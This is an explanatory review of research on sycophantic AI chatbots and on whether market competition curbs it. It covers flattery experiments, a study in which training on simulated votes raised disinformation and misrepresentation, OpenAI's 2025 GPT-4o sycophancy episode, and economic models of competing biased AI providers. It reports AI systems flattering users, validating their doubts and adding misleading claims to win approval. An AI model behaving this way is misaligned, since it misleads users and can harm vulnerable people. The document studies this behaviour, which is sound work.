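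To measure sycophancy, the experimenters listed 201 considerations for and against the choices and had another AI model mark which ones came up in each conversation, with human raters checking a sample. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it favoured the user's leaning than when it opposed it. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The chatbot leaned towards agreement and flattery in all 30 tasks.

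One would expect such an adviser to push people further the way they were already going. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this as polarisation, the gap between the average final choices of people who had leaned towards the higher option and people who had leaned towards the lower one. The effect of the chatbot on that gap is

ΔP = β_up − β_down,

where β_up and β_down are the changes that chatting made to each group's average choice. Chatting lowered the choices of the first group by 0.113 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices normally vary) and raised those of the second by 0.103. ΔP was therefore about −0.22. Without a chat the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so a short talk with a flattering chatbot closed about a fifth of it. Few specialists saw this coming. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

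The most likely explanation is that the chatbot mentioned enough things people had overlooked to outweigh its bias. Someone who leans towards signing up for a lot of dull counting work has probably already thought about the pay, so one sentence about boredom may influence them more than three sentences about pay.

The figure of 0.22 may be somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone who changed their mind had to move away from their initial leaning, and confusion alone would look like depolarisation. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with people's stated certainty, the average effect shrank to 0.13. A narrower gap is also not necessarily a benefit. A person who leans towards giving a stranger most of the money may already know what they want, and a chatbot that persuades them to give only half may not have helped them. Tasks with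 correct answers provide better evidence, and in those tasks the errors of people who had chatted with the baseline version were 0.12 standard deviations smaller.

Extra flattery undid much of this. The more sycophantic chatbot took the user's side in 77% of the considerations it raised and had almost no effect on the gap. It reduced errors less than the baseline version did, although that difference was not always statistically significant, and it made people more certain of their answers. A critic of the market argument would predict this combination of more confidence and smaller gains in accuracy.

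But people did not reward the more sycophantic chatbot. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. Participants also chose whether to have the same chatbot again in a later task, and the choice took effect for 1% of them. About 65% said yes overall, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. These differences are tiny, and the last could easily be chance. Having the newer model instead of the older one raised the share by more than 5 points. In this experiment, a provider would have gained more customers by improving its model than by making it more or less flattering.

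Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether the chatbots people use are more sycophantic than those in their experiment. They sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages, one for each task and leaning, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but 35 of the 54 were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic version. Sycophancy showed no clear upward trend after 2024. If the slight rise since then continued, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic version. The comparison covers only first replies under the experimenters' instructions, so it could miss flattery that builds over a long conversation or through a chatbot's memory of its user. It would also miss an update that a company released and withdrew within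 days.

People wanted the chatbot's help more with complex tasks and tasks that had correct answers, and less with moral ones, so they did not seek it out where it would mislead them most. Participants who used AI at least weekly were pulled back from their leanings more than the others were.

These results support the first premise, but only within a limited range. The experiment compared an ordinary level of flattery with a higher one. It included no chatbot less flattering than the products on sale, so it can't show whether people would make better decisions with less flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set flattery at about the level users like best. If so, competition has led to the level that maximises approval.

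### Talking about a personal problem

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did include a less flattering chatbot. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, and then discuss it briefly with each of three chatbots, labelled A, B and C, in random order. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one questioned the user's reasoning. All three ran on the same version of GPT-4o.

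When participants chose which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from random choice. The order of the conversations and the topic made no clear difference. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

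These reasons don't fit well with what people say they want. In a separate study by the same team, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want in a conversation about a personal problem. They thought understanding and validation were much more important from someone close to them than from an AI system, whereas practical advice mattered about equally from both. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) makes the general point that people's stated wishes about AI may not match what they prefer while using it. A provider that based its chatbot's design on a survey could therefore lose users to one that based its design on what people chose.

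Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those given a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about situations where someone was considering a questionable choice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. A content analysis found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people. By the end, however, its users were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group.

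That difference is small, and the team had classed the measure as exploratory. The two groups spent equal time with other people. The team detected no harm to users' general emotional well-being from the sycophantic chatbot, but also no lasting benefit, since its users felt no better understood by other people and no more open to being wrong. Still, feeling understood for 15 minutes may be worth something in itself. A widower who talks to a chatbot about his late wife may want company more than an accurate assessment of how he is grieving, so it would be odd to call his approval a mistake.

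### How one preference can produce both results

The two experiments used different tasks, comparison chatbots and measures of preference, and any of these differences could explain why their results seem to conflict.

Whether a study finds that users like flattery may depend most on which chatbot it uses for comparison. The neutral chatbot in the choice experiment was far blander than any on the market, because a second pass through the model removed any affirming language left in its replies. Suppose users on average would give 50 points to a chatbot that never affirms them, 60 to an ordinary one and 58 to one that affirms them in every reply. An experimenter who compared the constantly affirming chatbot with the ordinary one would correctly report that people dislike extra flattery, but one who compared it with the chatbot that never affirms would correctly report that the same people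 like it.

The tasks also differ in the consequences of flattery. In many of the economic problems, a wrong answer lost the participant a bonus, so they could lose money if an adviser kept quiet about a counterargument. There is no such penalty when someone describes a quarrel with their sister. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may have stronger effects where a person's identity or pride is involved. Their preference figures are averages over all the tasks, so we can't tell from them whether people enjoyed the extra flattery more in moral problems than in tax calculations. Personal conversations are also a sizeable part of the market. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turned to chatbots for personal support.

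One team asked people about each conversation separately, while the other made them compare three chatbots and choose one. A forced choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. If 273 out of 500 people each like the flatterer very slightly better, the result is 54.6%, the same as if they strongly preferred it. The questions also differed, and a person may want to continue a pleasant conversation but still want a blunter adviser for a later decision about money.

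An experiment could separate these explanations by adding the neutral chatbot to the economic tasks, or the ordinary one to the personal conversations. Until then, the simplest reading is that people like some affirmation, particularly on personal matters, but gain nothing from a chatbot that affirms them much more than current products do. If that is right, providers have a reason to flatter users and also a reason to limit how much they do it.

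### Learning from an audience's votes

Providers don't have to guess where that point lies, because they can train a model directly on what people choose. El and Zou ran two more experiments with the same design as their one on sales pitches for Amazon products. In one, the small Llama and Qwen models wrote campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates for the US Congress. In the other, they wrote social media posts from news articles. Both sets of instructions asked for persuasive text that stayed faithful to the source, and simulated voters or readers picked the winning text.

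Both training methods start from the same votes. The simpler one, which minimises the L(θ) given earlier, is called *rejection fine-tuning*. A vote tells the model which whole text won without showing which sentence won it. The second method, *text feedback*, adds that information by also training the model to predict what each member of the audience said about the two texts:

L_TF(θ) = L(θ) − λ E[Σᵢ log π_θ(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)].

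Here *tᵢ* is the comment of audience member *i*, *a* is the source text, *m₁* and *m₂* are the two competing texts, and λ is the weight given to the comments, which El and Zou set to 1. Suppose one simulated shopper writes that the battery life convinced her, and another writes that the word "revolutionary" put him off. A model that can predict such comments has learned something about what to put in the next pitch.

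The table gives El and Zou's results for the main audience. The contests are against the untrained model, so 50% means no improvement. In each pair of figures, rejection fine-tuning comes first and text feedback second.

| Setting and behaviour | Model | Contests won after training | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% |
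| | Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% |
| | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 26.69% | 30.01%, 29.87% |
| | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 23.02% | 24.45%, 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% |
| | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% |
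| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.60% | 1.69%, 1.86% |
| | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 0.98% | 1.24%, 1.37% |

The unwanted behaviour became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons. However, the paper's headline figures make the trade-off look worse than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation for Qwen. The most alarming figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, does come from the same model and training method as the engagement gain reported with it, but it amounts to about three more posts containing disinformation in every hundred.

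"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. Another model, GPT-4o, checked whether a text contained any figure that was missing from its source. In one case the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80, which is a real error in a news report but far from an organised lie. The test for populism looked for charged language such as "take back", which may be unpleasant without being false. For example, one candidate began as a defender of the Constitution and, after training, opposed an "assault" on it by the "radical progressive left".

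The simulated audience is the largest limitation. Some of its personalities came from films, and one was recognisably Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Such an audience can't show how often real shoppers would fall for a false claim, return the watch case, leave an angry review or buy elsewhere next time. In the reputation model's terms, the chance of detection was zero by design. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication.

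The pattern weakened when El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described by age, sex, income and education instead of a life story. The trained models won by larger average margins than before in sales and elections, but unwanted behaviour rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language still rose every time, while election disinformation stayed about the same on average and encouragement of unsafe acts mostly fell. How much deception helps a model win approval therefore depends on the audience. Part of the rise could also come from the retraining itself, since El and Zou compared their models with untrained ones and not with models trained on randomly chosen texts.

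A provider can refuse to let customers train models this way. When El and Zou tried to repeat the work with GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's training service, the company's checks blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### The update that testers liked

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally ran a version of the same experiment on the public. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday evening the company was changing the chatbot's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

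OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it decided to release the update based on the users' response.

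*The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Four of them said that users in the trial preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. This evidence comes from use of a real product, and it supports the view that users reward flattery. The Wall Street Journal's report *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* says that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on millions of daily comparisons in which users picked the response they preferred. Early versions did well with users but improved little on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning.

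Most flattery is hard to recognise from inside a single conversation, which is why trial users could enjoy what the public later rebelled against. A person whose poem gets lavish praise may believe it, and nobody else sees the exchange. After the release, people began to test the chatbot in public. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Anyone can see what is wrong with that answer, so a single user mocking it could alert thousands who had been enjoying the compliments. A large customer base raises the chance of detection in this way, and here users detected the flattery within a weekend.

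The episode supports the market argument in one respect, because OpenAI withdrew the update after its blatant flattery embarrassed the company. But the pressure came from complaints and from OpenAI's written principles, which already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI did not mention lost customers in either of its two statements, and a weekend is too short for many people to cancel a monthly subscription. If OpenAI had looked only at ratings and return visits, it would have had good reason to keep the update.

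The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, still flattered users, though more mildly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic. OpenAI chose it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding, and didn't release a less validating standard model, GPT-5, until August. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. This count can't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis, but it shows that some of the people who used the product most intensely were in no position to punish it for agreeing with them.

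### The customers who wanted it back

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and a different group of customers protested. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the company reversed course within 24 hours because of overwhelming requests from paying customers. Only subscribers got the old model back. OpenAI (2026), the later notice of the model's final retirement, says these users had wanted more time to move their work over, particularly creative work, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

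Here customers punished the removal of a flattering product faster than they had punished the flattery. But a model can be warm without flattering, just as a good teacher can be kind to a student and still say that the essay has no argument. GPT-5 also changed much more than the amount of agreement, and people often resent losing a tool they have grown used to. The protest is clear evidence that some subscribers valued the old model's manner, but weaker evidence that they valued being told they were right.

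The number of protesters is also hard to estimate. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, or about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). That figure understates the original demand, since non-subscribers could not choose the model and OpenAI had meanwhile made its newer models warmer. The company says the protesters' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users select a friendly style and adjust the warmth and enthusiasm. A small group of attached customers thus influenced a product that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, despite renewed protests.

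The complaints in April and August probably came from different people, so they don't show that users changed their minds. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit for discussions of sycophancy in the second half of 2025, and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments. Some users had become skilled at detecting it. They proposed deliberately bad business ideas, pretended to be somebody else, or asked a rival chatbot the same question. Others, often people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought an affirming chatbot for emotional support. Forum members who choose to write about flattery are not typical users, so the study can't be used to estimate the size of either group. It does suggest that there is demand for both agreeable and less agreeable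 chatbots, and that some of the people whom bad advice could harm most prefer the agreeable kind.

### Who comes back

A rating takes a second and costs nothing, so a defender of the market argument can fairly ask for evidence about what people do over months. OpenAI drew the same lesson from its April mistake, saying in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

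Long-term data could show whether people gradually tire of flattery or discover that it has misled them. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of this. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster than it did among users of the neutral one. Similar proportions of each group stayed to the end, but participants earned a bonus for finishing, so this is weak evidence about whether paying customers would stay.

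In late 2025, OpenAI was under commercial pressure to make ChatGPT warmer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Outside experts had found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. If the company was right about how users were reacting, its product had become better for some users but less attractive to users in general.

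Return visits are a doubtful measure of benefit. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. They may have turned to the chatbot because they were lonely, or it may have made them lonelier, but daily user numbers would look equally good either way.

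Newer figures don't isolate the effect of flattery. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling with subscriber losses. OpenAI had also missed several monthly sales targets after its rival Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. Buyers of coding tools can test much of what they get, so Anthropic's gains there may show customers rewarding quality where they can judge it. But the two companies' products differed in many ways besides flattery, and the report does not explain why subscribers left.

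## Rivalry between AI providers with their own aims

Many providers want more from their users than approval. A drug company might sponsor a medical AI assistant hoping that doctors will prescribe its drugs, and a chatbot's owner might want users to vote a certain way. The second premise of the market argument is that rivalry stops providers from pursuing such aims at users' expense. If one assistant keeps recommending its sponsor's drug, doctors can consult another. In recent economic models, this premise holds when users can tell which assistant serves them best and the providers are biased in different directions. If all the providers have the same bias, adding more of them may not help.

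### A user and several biased advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, worked out when a user can get good advice from AI systems even though no provider fully shares her interests. The user has to choose an action *a*, such as prescribing a particular drug. Her benefit, *u*(*a*, *y*), depends on the action and on facts *y* that she doesn't fully know. Each provider *i* values the result by its own measure, *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*). The game has five steps.

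1. Each provider fixes a *conversation rule*, which determines how its AI system replies to anything a user might write. All providers do this at the same time.
2. The user learns the rules. She then decides how to question the systems and how to act on their answers, and she makes the best choice open to her.
3. A case comes up, such as a particular patient. The user sees some of the facts and the AI systems see others.
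4. The user talks to each system in a separate, private conversation.
5. She acts, and her action determines the payoffs for her and for every provider.

A conversation rule corresponds roughly to a released model with its safety settings. Providers commit to it first because training a new model is slow and expensive. The game has no subscriptions or prices, and providers compete only over what the user does. For example, a drug company gains from a prescription even if a rival's assistant recommended the drug.

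Collina and colleagues compared the user's benefit in the equilibria of this game with what she would get from a single, perfectly aligned system, whose provider wanted exactly what she wants. The comparison depends on a condition they call *market alignment*. It holds with error ε if there are weights *wᵢ*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

|Σᵢ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

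for every action and every state of the facts. In words, some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own aims, even if no single provider does.

### Two drug companies and two talkative chatbots

Suppose a doctor chooses between drug A and drug B, and 60% of her patients do better on A. She scores 10 points for the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each drug's maker sponsors an assistant that can tell which drug suits a patient. Both companies care about the patient as much as the doctor does, but they also care about sales. The maker of A gets an extra *b*, which is 8 points if she prescribes A and −8 if she prescribes B. The maker of B gets the opposite. Their aims are then

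*U₁* = *u* + *b* and *U₂* = *u* − *b*,

and the average of the two is exactly *u*, so market alignment holds with no error.

If neither assistant gives useful advice, the doctor prescribes A to everyone. The table shows the average points per patient.

| | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither assistant helps | 6 | 14 | −2 |
| At least one tells the truth | 10 | 11.6 | 8.4 |

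The maker of A profits from the doctor's ignorance, but the maker of B gains 10.4 points by telling the truth, so ignorance is not an equilibrium. In general, if honesty would change the doctor's score by Δ*u* and the sales term by Δ*b*, it changes one company's payoff by Δ*u* + Δ*b* and the other's by Δ*u* − Δ*b*. These add up to 2Δ*u*, so as long as the doctor could still do better, at least one company gains by helping her.

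Collina and colleagues use drug companies as an example, and point out that every relevant company has to take part. The example also works only if every prescription one company loses goes to the other. Suppose a patient would get 10 points from physiotherapy and 5 from either drug, and both companies lose 8 points if the doctor prescribes no drug. If the doctor tosses a coin between the drugs, each company averages 5 points. If she orders physiotherapy, each gets 2. Neither company's assistant gains by mentioning physiotherapy, because both companies want her to prescribe a drug, even though they compete over which one.

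Providers can also all have the same bias. Suppose two chatbot companies both want longer sessions, and a user is deciding whether to stop or carry on. The right decision gives her 6 points and the wrong one 3. Each company gets her score plus a bonus *b*, which is 4 points if she carries on and 0 if she stops, so *U₁* = *U₂* = *u* + *b*. When she already has what she needs, stopping gives her 6 points and each company 6, while carrying on gives her 3 and each company 7. Any weighted sum of the companies' aims equals (*w₁* + *w₂*)(*u* + *b*), so carrying on scores *w₁* + *w₂* points more than stopping, although it is 3 points worse for her. The weights would have to add up to −3 to reproduce her preference, so no non-negative weights can remove the bias.

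The companies in this game also have no incentive to be candid. Suppose carrying on is the right decision 60% of the time. A user who gets no useful advice will always carry on and average 4.8 points, whereas with candid advice she would average 6. But a company whose chatbot told her when to stop would lose a point each time she stopped, so neither company offers that advice. Adding more companies with the same bias, even ten in total, would not change this.

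This result depends on each company gaining from a long session even when the user is talking to a rival's chatbot. Real companies earn mainly from their own users. If two uninformative chatbots each have half the market, each company averages 4.4 points per user in the whole market. A company whose candid chatbot attracted every user would average 8.4. Ordinary competition for customers can therefore overcome a shared bias, but only if users notice which chatbot is candid and switch to it.

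### What the theorems guarantee

The simplest result assumes that the user consults all the systems and draws the right conclusions from what they tell her. If a perfectly aligned system could lead her to the best action, given everything that she and the systems know, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that system. The proof is the drug-company argument with general weights. It also requires that the systems' messages can convey what she needs to know.

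Another version assumes a less calculating user, who honestly reports her current estimates in each round of conversation and then chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(λμₐ), where μₐ is her estimate of its value. She is more likely to choose actions she rates higher, and a larger λ means fewer mistakes. An aligned system now only has to teach her roughly what each action is worth. It can do this, for instance, when her information and the system's overlap, so that knowing one makes the other less valuable. Her random mistakes lower her expected payoff by at most log(*n*)/λ for *n* actions, which is about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 with four actions and λ = 20.

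But the guarantee in this version can require impractically long conversations. With four actions and a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires more than a quadrillion rounds to bring just one part of the estimation error down to 0.1. Real conversations might need far fewer rounds than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

The remaining result most closely matches how a company buys AI. The user evaluates every provider, chooses the one that would benefit her most on average, and deals only with it. Market alignment is then enough to guarantee her the benefit of a perfectly aligned system, minus 2ε. If she were getting less, any provider could win her over by offering the rule that is best for her, and at least one would prefer that outcome.

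Rivalry protects users because providers respond to each other. Just collecting several biased opinions doesn't give the same protection. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' aims add up exactly to the judge's, so their biases cancel out. But if each lawyer prepares as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer vouches for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones, which is as many guilty defendants as the lawyer can include while the judge still acquits. The judge therefore acquits half of the guilty and averages 5/3 points instead of 2. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would have reason to expose it.

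### Do AI systems differ in the right way?

Market alignment could arise by accident if developers all aim at the user's interests and miss in different directions. Collina and colleagues calculated how many systems this would take if the errors were independent and averaged out to zero. With *n* actions and *m* possible states, market alignment holds with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of systems exceeds

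[ln(2*nm*) − ln δ] / (2ε²).

For ten actions, ten states, a 5% chance of failure and an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives about 1,660 systems. Collina and colleagues list six companies as examples of providers, but six would only ensure an error below 0.83, which guarantees the user nothing. The formula's number is sufficient but not necessary, so a few systems may still be enough if they happen to differ in useful ways.

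In one of several tests, an AI model with a plain prompt stood in for a human and scored 1,000 moral scenarios. The same model then scored them again under 100 reworded prompts, which represented 100 imperfect copies of that human. The best combination with non-negative weights had an average squared error about 52% lower than the best single copy. In a similar test against real people's average film ratings, the reduction was about 75%. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single copy. The weights therefore matter, although the theorems don't require anyone to know them.

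The team also used American survey data to compare individual people's answers with those of nine language models. A weighted combination of models again usually matched a person better than any one model did. These results are encouraging, but none of the tests involved companies with something to sell. A commercial interest pushes every answer the same way, unlike rewording a prompt, which produces scattered errors. The tests also measured average errors, while the theorems require a small error in every possible case.

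Another experiment simulated the rivalry itself, using small payoff tables and up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. In most cases, going from one provider to two improved the user's outcome significantly. If this carries over to real markets, adding a single well-placed competitor could give users much of the benefit of competition.

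### Personalised and anonymous models

People want different things, so one user can't represent them all. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users, each of whom picks one provider. A *personalised* AI model can follow a different conversation rule for each user, like a chatbot that remembers its users. An *anonymous* one follows the same rule for everyone, like a model that anybody can download.

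Personalised models need only *weak market alignment*. This means, first, that a provider's aims split into separate parts for separate users. Up to a small error,

*Uⱼ* = Σᵢ *λⱼᵢFⱼᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *y*) + *cⱼ*,

where *Fⱼᵢ* is how much provider *j* likes what user *i* does and *λⱼᵢ*, which is never negative, is how much that user matters to it. Second, each user's own benefit must be close to a non-negative weighted sum of the *Fⱼᵢ* across providers, plus a constant. This is the drug-company condition applied to one user at a time. When it holds, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know. A provider can improve its offer to one user without changing what it tells anyone else, so a user who is doing badly is always worth winning over for somebody.

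With anonymous models, the same condition can leave every user with no help. Suppose two seed companies know which of many crops will do well next year, and two farmers, Ann and Ben, do not. The first company gains 1 point if Ann plants the right crop and 2 points if Ben leaves his field empty. The second gains 1 point if Ben plants the right crop and 2 if Ann leaves her field empty. A farmer with no information leaves the field empty, because a guess would probably be wrong. If the models are anonymous, each company must tell both farmers the same thing. A company then earns 1 point if both farmers learn the right crop and 2 if neither does, so both companies stay silent. With personalised models, the first company can advise only Ann and the second only Ben, so both farmers plant the right crop.

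Anonymous models serve everyone under *strong market alignment*, provided that they can also reveal all their information. Strong alignment requires each provider's aims to be close to a non-negative weighted sum of the users' own benefits, and at least one provider must give each user positive weight. No provider then wants any user to fail. However, a new user can remove this protection. In one example, a provider honestly informs its only user, who scores 1. A second user then arrives whom the provider would rather keep passive, so it stops informing either of them and the first user's score falls to 2/3. With personalised models, the first user keeps their guarantee whoever else arrives.

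Collina and colleagues again used survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weighted combinations of models matched the groups' opinions better as the number of models grew, though some groups were harder to match than others. Errors were about 30 to 40% larger for strong alignment than for weak alignment. Many individual models gave almost no weight to at least one group, but two or three models together covered the groups much better.

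This case for personalisation seems to conflict with the models of slanted news, in which a newspaper stayed honest because it had to print one story for two opposing camps. The two can be reconciled because the effect of personalisation depends on what users can judge. Users in this model know how much each provider's advice would benefit them, so a personalised offer can win them only by being better for them. If users instead prefer whichever answer agrees with them, a provider can use personalisation to please them all without informing them.

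### When quality depends on other users

In the models so far, a provider chooses the quality of its advice directly. Many digital services also learn from their users, so their quality depends partly on how many users they have. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2023) models two such platforms competing for users. Each platform chooses a *bandit algorithm*, a method for choosing repeatedly among options of unknown value while learning from the results. A film service, for instance, has to decide how often to recommend a film it knows people like and how often to try one it knows little about.

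Their main finding is that competition does not perfectly align the outcome with users' interests. This can happen, for example, when each platform keeps its data to itself. Suppose the old platform's quality is 50 points plus 0.4 for every percent of users it has, and a newcomer with a better algorithm starts from 60 points and improves at the same rate. If everyone is on the old platform, they get 90. Anyone who moves to the newcomer alone gets about 60, so nobody moves, although everyone would get 100 if they all moved together.

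Jagadeesan and colleagues found misalignment even when the platforms share their data, though for a different reason. Sharing would remove the old platform's advantage in the example, but it could weaken the incentive to experiment. A service that tries an unknown film risks annoying its own users, while its rival learns just as much from the result.

Stronger competition can even make users worse off. In a related model from *Competing Bandits* (2020), fierce competition led two firms to adopt "greedy" algorithms, which always choose what looks best at the moment and therefore learn little. Users fared better when each firm had some users it did not have to compete for, because the firm was then free to experiment. In these models, rivalry leads firms to satisfy current users at the expense of later ones.

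### Two genies in a village

A provider that wants to do less harm may offer a product that pleases people less. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) examines when such a product can displace one that seeks approval. The setting is a village with a genie at each end. Westly always announces that a wish has come true and does whatever will make the villager believe it. Eastly asks questions, proposes changes and sometimes refuses. It scores each possible response for four kinds of harm (greed, ego, aggression and deceit, a list Lewis-Sandy took from Jain ethics) and picks the one with the lowest score. Villagers who haven't tried Eastly think it is stalling.

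Villagers compare experiences and tend to switch to the genie that seems to serve people better. If *X* is the share of villagers who use Eastly, its apparent advantage is

*D*(*X*) = (*u₂* − *u₁*) + *W* − *M* − *A₂* + *A₁s₁*(*X*) + *A₂s₂*(*X*).

*u₂* − *u₁* is how much more useful Eastly actually is to the person making the wish, and is usually negative. *W* is the harm to others that Eastly avoids, to the extent that villagers care about it. *M* is how much Westly exaggerates its success, and *A₂* is how much newcomers underrate Eastly. The last two terms are the corrections villagers make as they hear from each other. Each person starts to pay attention once Eastly's share passes a personal threshold, and *s₁* and *s₂* rise as the share passes more people's thresholds.

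In one combination of values from the ranges that Lewis-Sandy considers, measured in units of *M*, Eastly is 0.1 less useful to the individual, *W* is 1, *A₁* is 0.8 and *A₂* is 0.3. Half the villagers start to pay attention once Eastly's share reaches 30%. Eastly's advantage is then −0.4 when nobody uses it and reaches zero when about 23% do. The village tends to drift back to Westly below this tipping point, and Eastly very probably takes over above it. The odds favour Eastly overall if its disadvantage at any share *X* below one half is also no greater than its advantage at 1 − *X*.

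Eastly also has to win in time. Every wish uses up a resource that does not renew itself, such as attention or trust, and Westly's harms become common knowledge only after enough of them have accumulated. If the village needs 300 bad wishes to see the pattern and each wish uses 2 units of patience, a stock of 1,000 units is enough but a stock of 500 is not. Crossing the tipping point by chance also takes much longer in a larger village. The number of villagers must therefore lie within a window,

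1/(½ − *X\**) < *N* ≲ (*η*/Δ*V*) ln(*B*),

where *X\** is the tipping point, *η* measures how random the switching is, Δ*V* is the size of the barrier below the tipping point, and *B* is the resource budget, measured by how many spontaneous trials of Eastly it allows. The upper limit grows only with the logarithm of *B*, so a budget ten times as large adds a fixed number of villagers rather than multiplying their number by ten. *N* counts independent sources of experience, not people. A million users who all repeat the same few stories count as a small village.

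Even if Eastly wins, the village may be worse off. Suppose the villagers tell Eastly that they value honesty above all. It then refuses dishonest wishes but grants greedy ones, which improves its own scores but harms the whole village years later. In Lewis-Sandy's examples, a harmful Eastly like this can take over only if it is much more useful to individuals than Westly, by about 0.8 in units of *M*. Once everyone uses it, the villagers can no longer discover the problem by comparing it with Westly, and nothing in the model would reverse the change.

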